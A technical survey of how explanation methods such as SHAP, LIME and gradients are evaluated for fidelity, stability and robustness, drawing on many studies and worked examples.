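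These results are limited evidence against SHAP, because SHAP was explaining the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2. A feature can help the probe predict sentiment without affecting the next word GPT-2 chooses, so SHAP could be right about the probe and still fail the test. The results also cover only one small model, one layer and one task, and with random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Intervening inside the model also doesn't fully avoid the out-of-distribution problem, because artificially raising a feature can produce a pattern of activity that no real sentence would cause.

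## Tests with a known right answer

A known-answer test, unlike a removal test, uses a model or dataset built so that the tester already knows which features matter. The tester can grade an explainer against that answer, and can also grade a fidelity measure by checking the score it gives to an explanation that is certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

### Models simple enough to read

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, so anyone can list the features it used for a given input. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number computed from the count of each shape. For each of 2,000 further images, they listed the pixels the tree used and weighted each one by how well its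 question had separated the training images. They treated these weighted lists as perfect explanations and scored them with four common fidelity measures.

They did this once with shapes on a black background, where a blacked-out pixel looks normal, and once with shapes on photographs of textures, where it doesn't.

| Measure | Perfect score, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
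|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Faithfulness Estimate is the correlation between the features' scores and the changes in output when each feature is altered alone. Faithfulness Correlation does the same with several features altered at once. Region Perturbation averages the drop in output as regions are altered in ranked order. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change, and it has no upper limit.

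Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use. Scores on both correlation measures fell on textured backgrounds, although the explanations came from the trees in the same way for both backgrounds. This is good evidence that unnatural inputs distort these measures. The imperfect scores on black backgrounds are weaker evidence, because the key and the measures are based on different definitions of reliance.

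Suppose a tree checks pixel A and outputs 1 if it is bright. If A is dark, the tree checks pixel B and outputs 1 if B is bright and 0 if it isn't. On an image where both are bright, the tree reads only A, so the key lists A alone. But if A is darkened, the tree checks B and still outputs 1, so a removal measure shows no effect for A. Both results are correct, because the key lists the pixels the tree read, while the measure tests whether changing a pixel changes the output.

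Results from simple models may not hold for complex ones. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used very simple models to try to establish the right answers for images. They found this of limited use because the results did not match those from more complex models and datasets.

### Scores from different models

Even a perfect explanation often cannot reach a Region Perturbation score of 1, so the score of 0.22 may be better than it looks. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that each compute a weighted sum of four yes-or-no features. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With every feature present, both output 1.0, and the weights are the correct attribution. Region Perturbation is a type of area over the perturbation curve (AOPC),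 which is the average drop in output as features are removed in ranked order.

| Features removed | Drop, first model | Drop, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model depends mostly on one feature. The best possible score also depends on how the model combines features. When a model needs only one of two features, as with the salary and the guarantor, removing one doesn't change the prediction, which lowers the best possible score. In another pair of four-feature examples, the best possible score is 0.6 for a model built from "or" rules and 0.925 for one built from "and" rules.

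Edin and colleagues suspect that flip measures have the same flaw, and their linear models confirm it. If both models predict "yes" when the output is above 0.5, the first model's prediction flips after two features are removed and the second's after one. DFFOT, the fraction of features removed before the label flips, is then 0.50 for the first model's explanation and 0.25 for the second's, even though both explanations are perfect.

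The limits also differ between real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible on one and poor on the other. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared such scores across models, some of them to argue that a new training method makes models easier to explain. Their remedy is to rescale each score:

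normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits means trying every removal order, which is feasible only for very short texts. An approximate search keeps only the few most promising orders at each step. On a model the size of BERT, this takes about a minute for a hundred-word text and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. News stories needed a much wider search than reviews.

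Rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explainers. On news stories, the rank correlation between the original and rescaled comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explainers. Without rescaling, it is therefore fairly safe to compare explainers on one model, but not to compare models. Even a rescaled score of 1 means only that the explainer found the removal order that lowers the output fastest, which on a real network may be the order that makes the text look strangest.

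### Planted signals and triggers

To test explainers on the large networks that people use, researchers add a pattern to the training data that predicts the label, then check whether the explainer marks it. Baer and colleagues did this with their artificial time series.

The main objection is that a network may learn something other than the whole pattern, such as only the edges of a level shift in those time series. An explainer that marked the whole pattern would then get credit for marking features the network ignored. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to image tests, which often reward an explanation for marking the "correct" region whether or not the model used it.

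Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, find related faults in earlier answer keys. Outlines drawn around objects for training give only part of the answer. In computer-generated scenes, a network can also use an object's shadow, which falls outside the outline. An earlier benchmark with planted triggers did not guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the prediction.

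The BackX benchmark also uses a backdoor, which is a response that someone trains into a network. Researchers stamp a trigger pattern on some training images, give those images a false label, and retrain the network until the trigger controls its prediction. To score an explainer, they use it to explain predictions on triggered images, then replace the pixels it marks with the corresponding pixels from the clean originals. If the explainer has found the trigger, this restores an ordinary photograph, so the test avoids the black patches of a deletion test.

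Yang and colleagues judge benchmarks by four criteria. The test should leave the model unchanged, keep the inputs similar to the training data, have an answer that can be checked, and use a score that responds to errors in the attribution. Removing features without retraining the model fails the second criterion, and ROAR fails the first because it retrains. BackX does well on their criteria, but it tests explanations of a network altered to contain a backdoor.

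A trigger provides stronger evidence than an ordinary planted signal because the tester can compare predictions with and without it. The comparison shows that something in the trigger changed the prediction, but not which part. Triggers are also unusually easy to explain, so an explainer that finds one decisive patch may still do badly on an ordinary photograph, where the network combines many weaker cues.

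### Data with nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead removed every signal from the data. They generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, gave them random labels, and trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 8,000 of them, with ten random seeds. The networks did no better than chance on new sequences. Neither the identity of a word nor its position predicted the label, so over many sequences an unbiased explainer should rank each of the 20 positions first about equally often.

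The table shows how far the top-ranked positions were from an even spread, where 0 is perfectly even and 1 is the maximum distance.

| Contents of the sequences | Gradient, BERT | Gradient, ModernBERT | Integrated Gradients, BERT | Integrated Gradients, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Commas and full stops | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
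| 20 different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most cases. On ModernBERT with commas and full stops, they scored the start of the sequence much higher than the rest.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal this. On the sequences of different punctuation marks, both stayed between −0.07 and 0.01 for all six explainers, so the gradient method looked no worse than the rest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot detect such biases in a model that has failed to learn its task. This limitation is real but was predictable, because a network that has learned nothing gives nearly the same probability whichever words are removed. Although a ranking still has to put one word first, the scores correctly show that no word mattered much.

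The known answer may also be wrong for some networks. Random labels ensure that the data contain no position signal, but a network may still respond slightly to position because of its earlier training or starting weights. However, the explainers gave different results for the same networks, so they cannot all be measuring such a response correctly.

A second experiment used networks that had learned their task almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues joined sentences in sets of three, either all describing causes or none doing so, and used each set in all six orders. If one sentence in a set provides the strongest evidence, it therefore appears first, second and third equally often. For ModernBERT's predictions of the causal class, LIME's results were almost even across the three positions, with a distance of 0.01 from an even split, while a version of SHAP scored 0.11. This comparison does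 not show which method was right, because the network itself may have given more weight to one position.

### Random scores as a known wrong answer

Random attributions can serve as known wrong answers for almost any model, and they require no special data. In the comparison described earlier, Chan and colleagues counted how often each measure ranked a real explanation above a random one. The real explanation might not be better in every pair, so they proved a bound on the resulting error. If the real explanation is better with a probability above 1 − ε, the measured success rate is within ε of the true one. For example, if the real explanation were not better in one pair in 20, the 77% for comprehensiveness on BERT could be off by up to 5 percentage points.

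Nobody knows how large ε is. Basu and Chakraborty found that some gradient explanations do worse than chance, which suggests that ε may not be small for every model. A measure may be right to rank such an explanation below random scores, but Chan and colleagues would count that as an error.

They also tested two correlation measures. One removes words one at a time and compares each word's score with the resulting probability. It ranked the real explanation higher in 67% of pairs on BERT, slightly less often than DFFOT, and in 71% on the convolutional network. The other, called monotonicity, restores words from least to most important and checks whether the probability rises with their scores. It ranked the real explanation higher in 73% of pairs on BERT and 75% on the convolutional network. Both measures needed 87 model runs per explanation on average. Comprehensiveness needed five and did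 better on both networks.

Two measures can both beat random scores and still disagree about real explanations. Chan and colleagues give the example of the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", classified by the convolutional network. DFFOT ranked LIME's explanation best of four and sufficiency ranked it worst. Word omission, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it, came last on DFFOT and first on sufficiency. Integrated Gradients came second and plain gradients third on both.

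DFFOT removes the top words and sufficiency keeps only those words, so the two measures can disagree for the same reason that the salary explanation failed a deletion test and passed a retention test. Sufficiency does better on average in the comparison with random scores, but that doesn't establish which measure is right about this review.

### How far measures agree

Tomsett and colleagues had found widespread disagreement three years earlier. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs and compared four explainers with an edge detector. The edge detector outlines shapes in the image without using the network, so a sound measure should rank it last.

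The edge detector came last on some measures, but it did best when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, a test in which a small drop in probability is good. It gives low scores to blocks of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. SHAP was among the best explainers when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but it did worse than random removal when the least relevant were removed first. This appears to be partly because the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing contrary evidence could do little to raise its confidence. On the 1,600 images where it was at most 80% confident, SHAP beat random removal.

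Tomsett and colleagues also treated each image as a judge ranking the explainers, and measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when all judges agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, so the explainer with the best average score may not give the best explanation of a new image. These figures come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as a demonstration of what can go wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of their checks for other image measures and notes that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid measure.

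The problem also occurs with tabular data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Feature Ablation scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is replaced with its average. The study groups models by accuracy, and the table gives the range of the group averages for inputs that all three models classified correctly.

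| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |

Feature Ablation scores by far the best on Faithfulness Estimate because the measure compares an explainer's scores with changes in the model's output, and Feature Ablation's scores are nearly those same changes. Pereira and colleagues recognise this and consider Selectivity, which removes features cumulatively in ranked order, a fairer comparison. But within any group of models, the three explainers' averages on Selectivity differed by no more than about 0.04. The explainers may be equally good, or Selectivity may not be sensitive enough to detect their differences. A control that removes features in random order would help to distinguish these possibilities.

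### Equally accurate models

Models with similar accuracy can reach their predictions in different ways, and researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set. Rawal and colleagues argue that a good evaluation should reward explanations that show these differences, and that comparing explanations with an ideal answer often hides them. In their example, one linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a similar model has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature matters relatively more in the first model, but common scores check only whether an explanation gets the order and signs of the weights right, so they reward the same explanations for both models.

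They also object to using one set of weights as the answer for every input. For the lender's refused applicant, an answer key made from the weights would rank job tenure first and mark SHAP's correct answer, debt, as wrong. These objections are strong against fixed keys and scores based only on order, but they don't rule out a key calculated separately for each model and input, such as each weight times the feature's distance from its average, if the comparison accounts for size.

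Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that needs no known right answer and creates no artificial inputs. For each input, it takes the top n features in the explanation and finds the real cases most similar to the input on those features alone. It then uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess the model's prediction for the input. The score is the share of correct guesses.

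Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models built to mislead explainers, each of which relied on a single known feature. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones every time, at 0.96 or more. A measure based on altering important features failed on three of the ten models, and one based on altering unimportant features failed on seven.

AXE gives a high score to an explanation whose features predict the model's output, even if the model doesn't use those features. For the lender that reads only annual income, monthly income identifies the same neighbours, so an explanation that names monthly income scores just as well. Class imbalance can also inflate scores. If a model approves 98% of applicants, the neighbours will mostly be approvals whichever features the explanation lists, so even a useless explanation could score about 98%.

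In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) train the same kind of network on different parts of a dataset and want the explanations to agree when both networks are right. Agreement suggests that the evidence is general, but it doesn't test fidelity, because two networks can be right for different reasons. Fel and colleagues separate the two properties, noting that an explanation can be faithful to a model that predicts at random.

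Researchers can test whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine ratings. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine ratings. They explained these models with SHAP and LIME, shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and checked whether the predictions moved as the explanations implied.

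| Check | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom feature moved the prediction at least as much as the top one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between scores and effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Models with different top features did not differ in sensitivity as expected | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |

Random attributions would give a rank correlation of about zero, so both explainers found something real. The last row covers pairs of models with different top features. Each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was, but this was usually not the case. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many such differences come from the explainer. The evidence is limited, because SHAP gave different top features for only 10% to 12% of model pairs, and LIME for 3% or fewer. All the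 surviving models were also tree-based, so they may not have differed much.

Their checks also implicitly assume a right answer, which is that a feature's score should reflect the size of its effect when the feature is shifted by a fixed amount. SHAP doesn't guarantee this. For the lender's average applicant, it gives income, debt and job tenure scores of zero because each equals its average. Raising the debt would still lower the lender's score for the applicant, so the check would count a correct explanation as a failure.

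## Repeated-run measurements of stability

Repeated runs can measure stability without known correct explanations or altered test inputs, so stability tests avoid the main problems of fidelity tests. But they detect only random error, not errors that recur in every run.

### Where the variation comes from

LIME varies because each run draws new, randomly altered copies of the input. SHAP randomly chooses which feature subsets to evaluate and which rows to use to fill in absent features. These rows come from a background dataset, usually a sample of the training data. Training often starts from random weights, so a bank that retrains its model on the same data may get a different model, and therefore new explanations. The old and new explanations may both be right, since they describe different models.

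To measure one source, the tester holds the others fixed. For SHAP, this means:

| Source being measured | Model | Background rows | Feature subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New in each run | Same | Same |
| Background | Same | New in each run | Same |
| Subset sampling | Same | Same | New in each run |

Software can make randomness hard to control. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the seed setting for subsets in KernelSHAP does not control all of its internal randomness. With few features, a tester can avoid the problem by evaluating every subset, since eight features have only 256 subsets.

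### Comparing two runs

Suppose two runs explain the same refusal by an invented lender. The table gives the sizes of the scores, ignoring their signs.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Income | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Job tenure | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Savings | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Guarantor | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Researchers use four main measures:

- **Euclidean distance** is the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores. Four scores differ by 0.005, so the distance is 0.01.
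- **Top-k Jaccard distance** is 1 minus the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in either. The top threes share debt and income and contain four different features in all, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. One shared feature would give 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and none would give 1. The order within each list doesn't matter.
- **Spearman's rank correlation** compares the positions of all the features. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and here it is 0.8. A swap at the bottom counts as much as a swap at the top.
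- **Rank-biased overlap** finds the share of features that the two runs have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages these shares with more weight on the early ones. The shares here are 0, 1, 2/3, 1 and 1. If each depth gets 80% of the weight of the one before, and the last depth gets whatever weight is left, the overlap is 0.76.

The two runs are very close in Euclidean distance but have different leading features. Conversely, a third run that repeated run 1 but doubled debt's score to 0.120 would be six times as far from run 1 as run 2 is, yet have the same ranking as run 1. The Jaccard distance is the most relevant measure for a refusal letter that lists the top few reasons. Euclidean distance is more useful to someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed.

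### Five runs of SHAP on the same person

Hwang and colleagues trained five types of model on four datasets: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data). They held each trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times on every test case, with a new random sample of 100 background rows each time. The table gives results for FT-Transformer, which had the highest rates, as the share of the ten pairs of runs per case in which the top three features differed.

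| Dataset | Model predicts | Test cases | Features | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | 198 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 79 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 9,192 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious late payment | 9,000 | 10 | 49% |

Some of these changes are only swaps between third and fourth place. But the leading feature differed in 43% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4% on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes. Many features in Give Me Some Credit have small average scores, so slight changes can reorder them.

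FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The amount of credit ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the applicant's credit history from third to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This was unusual, as the typical applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs. Explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, but the reverse was true for several models on Give Me Some Credit.

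Hwang and colleagues calculated random baselines to judge whether a distance was large. For Euclidean distance, they compared two random divisions of a total score of 0.4 among the features, with most of the score going to the same third of the features both times. For the ranking measures, they randomly disturbed the same ranking twice and compared the results. They varied the settings and took the lowest baseline as the threshold. Almost no pairs exceeded the Euclidean threshold, while up to 49% exceeded the Jaccard threshold. They conclude that Euclidean distance can make unstable explanations look stable.

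That contrast arises partly because the Euclidean threshold is lenient and the Jaccard threshold is strict. For Give Me Some Credit, the threshold formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125, so two runs would have to differ by nearly a third of the total score to exceed it. The Jaccard threshold is below 0.5, the smallest distance possible when a top three changes, so every change exceeds it. The counts of changed top threes are informative without any baseline.

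Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different seeds while holding the explainer's seed fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on German Credit and Diabetes, with exceptions for some models. Rerunning SHAP caused more disagreement on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models trained on little data vary more. The background sample may also contribute. Its 100 rows make up almost a third of the Diabetes training data but less than 0.3% of the Give Me Some Credit training data, so two Diabetes runs share many more background rows.

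### A steadier background can change the answer

Researchers often make SHAP more stable by replacing the random background rows with a summary made by K-means, an algorithm that groups the training data into clusters and represents each by a typical point. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. They then compared the results with a reference explanation that used all the training data as the background.

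On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with K-means backgrounds were about three to eight times as far from the reference as those with random backgrounds. For the decision tree, 89% of explanations with K-means backgrounds had a different top three from the reference, compared with 6% of those with random backgrounds.

A model's output for an average customer can differ from its average output over real customers. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose debt is below 40% of income, and SHAP's background data contains two customers, with debts of 10% and 60%. The lender approves the first and refuses the second, so the average output is 0.5. K-means with one cluster would replace them with a single customer at 35%, whom the lender would approve, so the output would be 1. For a refused applicant, whose output is 0, SHAP's score for debt would change from −0.5 to −1. A stability test would not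 detect this change, because the score would be −1 in every run.

Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, because a different background defines a different comparison. An explanation that uses a K-means background correctly compares the applicant with the summary points. But a reader who takes it as a comparison with the bank's real customers will be misled, and the mistake is harder to notice because the explanation is stable across runs.

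### How much of a ranking to trust

Conti and colleagues ask how many of the top features an explainer can put in a reliable order. They ran LIME, SHAP and another explainer, DiCE, 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets, along with a generator of random scores. For each feature, the 50 scores form a distribution. They measure the separation between two features as

separation = 1 − (area under both curves / area under either curve)

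The separation between two features is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if every pair of features among its top k has a separation of at least 0.9, and its score is the largest such k.

For normal distributions with the same spread, a separation of 0.9 means the two features' average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the scores also vary independently, a single run would put the features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

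With a random forest, SHAP scored at least as high as LIME on every input in two datasets, on 96% of inputs in a third and on 74% in the fourth. On the first two datasets, SHAP used so many samples that its runs were almost identical. This makes the top score easy to get, because even a tiny gap between two features counts as complete separation if the noise is smaller. As Conti and colleagues point out, an unfaithful explainer can also get the top score. If two features are about equally important, a faithful explainer can score badly because the features have no reliable order.

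A set of features can be reliable even when their order is not. On a dataset of customers who might cancel a service, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four were clearly separated in only about 30%.

### Repeated runs of LIME

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) introduced two measures of how stable LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. Both range from 0 to 1, with higher values for more stable explanations. The Variables Stability Index compares which features the runs select, and the Coefficients Stability Index compares the coefficients they give to the same feature. If every run selects debt and income but debt's coefficient keeps changing, the first index is high and the second is low. *OptiLIME* later used both indices to search for the most stable explanation whose surrogate still fits the model well.

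Explanations of image classifications can depend heavily on how the image is divided into regions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tested LIME on invoices, budgets and forms, using a network that sorts scanned pages into 16 categories. It compared Quickshift and SLIC, two standard methods that group similar neighbouring pixels, with boxes around blocks of text and a plain grid of 16 rectangles.

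| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Grid of 16 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

LIME estimates one coefficient per region, so an image with many regions needs more altered copies to produce stable coefficients. Adding copies improved stability for every method, most quickly for those with few regions. The grid was the most stable, but the text boxes did better on both measures of fidelity. The fidelity scores are only roughly comparable, because masking a large rectangle removes more of the page than masking a small patch. Dividing each page into two halves might be even more stable, but it would show little about what the network had used.

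LIME can be much more stable on tabular data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran LIME and KernelSHAP on a random forest that predicts income, using 120 people from a US census dataset. The median rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's higher stability is not surprising, since it used 60,000 altered inputs per explanation (1,500 subsets combined with 40 background rows), while LIME used 5,000.

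### Remedies that reduce the error and remedies that hide it

Taking more samples reduces sampling error, though with diminishing returns. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of explanations whose top three features changed from 49% to 19% for FT-Transformer. On Diabetes, the disagreement fell to about zero when Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows and every subset of features. On German Credit, even with all 790 training rows in the background, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs of runs for the two neural networks. This remaining disagreement probably comes from sampling the feature subsets, because SHAP evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible ones.

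Averaging several runs on the same model works in the same way. If SHAP evaluates every subset, the average of five runs with 100 background rows each equals the result of one run with all 500. Using several runs also lets the tester measure the remaining noise and report the range of each feature's rank. Averaging doesn't correct an error that all the runs share, such as the shift caused by a K-means background.

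Averaging over retrained models is different because it changes what the explanation describes. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) observed in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* that accurate models often have different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP explanations from models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of comparisons, and the explanations differed most between different kinds of model, such as tree-based and linear ones. Extra sampling would not remove these differences.

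Retraining the same kind of model can also reorder features, especially correlated ones such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models, which they report brings reversals below 1%, and reporting a tie when two features are equally important. They give the number of models needed to order a pair of features as

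M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gap is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth, the formula gives 271. With normally distributed gaps, an average over M models puts the pair in the wrong order about 5% of the time.

Such an average can help someone studying which features predict default in general. But a refused applicant's decision came from one model, and the average may not describe any of the models that went into it. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, rebuilt a published search for disease markers, refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients, and listed the top 50 genes from the averaged explanations. The closest single model had only 23 of them in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in the top 50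 of all 20 models.

Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but does not reduce the sampling error. The German Credit applicant with five different explanations would get the same one every time, and the bank would not see that another seed gives different reasons. A bank could also try several seeds and keep the explanation it preferred. A fixed seed still helps an auditor reproduce a result, as long as the auditor also tries other seeds.

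Sharing a seed can also make comparisons more precise. Patel replaced people's exact ages with a few broad age bands and compared LIME's explanations before and after, using the same seed for both. The median rank correlation was at least 0.986, higher than the 0.944 between two runs on unchanged data with different seeds. It was higher because both explanations used the same random perturbations, which cancelled out most of the sampling noise, and not because the age bands made LIME more stable. Patel therefore recommends measuring how much an explanation moves when only the seed changes, and reporting that figure beside any claimed effect.

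Deterministic explainers, which return the same answer every time, need the same scrutiny. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, removes that source of error by calculating the effects of the subsets exactly. Its scores can still depend on the chosen background, and they change when the bank retrains the model. A plain gradient also never varies between runs, but the removal test contradicted its ranking for the first lender's refused applicant.

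## Input-noise measurements of robustness

Even an explainer with no randomness can give very different explanations for two slightly different inputs. To measure robustness, a tester runs the explainer on an input and on a slightly altered copy, then compares the two sets of scores. A large difference is hard to interpret because the explainer may be erratic or the model may treat the two inputs differently.

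### Ratios, maximum changes and relative changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio they can find near the input x:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of scores for x, x′ is any input within a chosen distance of x, and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance. The formula is called the local Lipschitz estimate, after Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. Categories such as "married" cannot change slightly, so for categorical data the estimate compares x with similar real cases in the test set.

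*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposes max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division. It is the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ for x′ within the chosen distance of x.

Agarwal and colleagues divide the percentage change in the explanation by one of three quantities. Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal representation, the activity of a hidden layer. Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw class scores. Despite their names, all three measures are higher when explanations are less robust.

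The function max(0, x), a standard building block of neural networks, shows how far these measures can differ. Its gradient is 0 at x = −0.01 and 1 at x = 0.01, and both values are correct. The table compares the two points, starting from 0.01.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 1 / 0.02 | 50 |
| Change in explanation (max-sensitivity) | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Relative to input | 100% / 200% | 0.5 |
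| Relative to output | 100% / 0.01 | 100 |

If the starting point is −0.01 instead, both relative measures are undefined, because they divide by the starting score, which is zero. The Lipschitz ratio is 500 for the points −0.001 and 0.001, and it keeps growing as the points get closer together. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the scores do.

### When an explanation ought to change

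The ratio of 50 does not mean the explanation is bad. An explainer that returned 0.5 at both points would get a perfect score of zero but be wrong at both. Yeh and colleagues observe that an explanation that never changes, whatever the input, has the best possible max-sensitivity. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) treats very small Lipschitz values as undesirable too, because they indicate that an explanation barely responds to the input.

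This can reverse a ranking even on a simple model. In the first lender's model, SHAP's scores change with the applicant's figures at rates set by the weights, so the largest possible Lipschitz ratio is 0.10, the weight on job tenure. The raw gradient gives every applicant the same three weights, so its ratio is zero, the best possible score. The gradient would therefore score better than SHAP on a robustness test, even though the removal test contradicted the gradient's ranking.

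A model's behaviour can change even when its predicted class doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to separate two classes of points. Every altered copy of one point kept the same predicted class, but some copies had internal representations close to those of points in the other class. For those copies, the network reached the same class in a different way, and a faithful explanation might need to show that.

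They then tested six explainers and a random control on credit, bail and income data, using 100 test cases per dataset and 50 altered copies of each case. SmoothGrad's explanations were the most robust on the representation and output measures, but no explainer was completely robust.

### Random noise and worst-case search

Concern about robustness grew out of demonstrations on images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images so that the predicted label stayed the same but the saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as pictures, changed greatly. They said this did not mean the explanation methods were broken. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similar effect with a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 on the original and 0.7307 on an almost identical copy, yet the gradient maps looked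 very different.

Those images came from a deliberate search for the worst case, and ordinary noise usually has a milder effect. *CAMEO* (2026) measured this effect on 3,000 skin images by adding random noise too faint to see and comparing the Grad-CAM maps from before and after. It used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical pictures. The average was 0.758, and about a quarter of the images scored below 0.7. An average like this describes what a clinic might see in everyday use, but it is little guide to how much someone could change the maps by choosing the noise.

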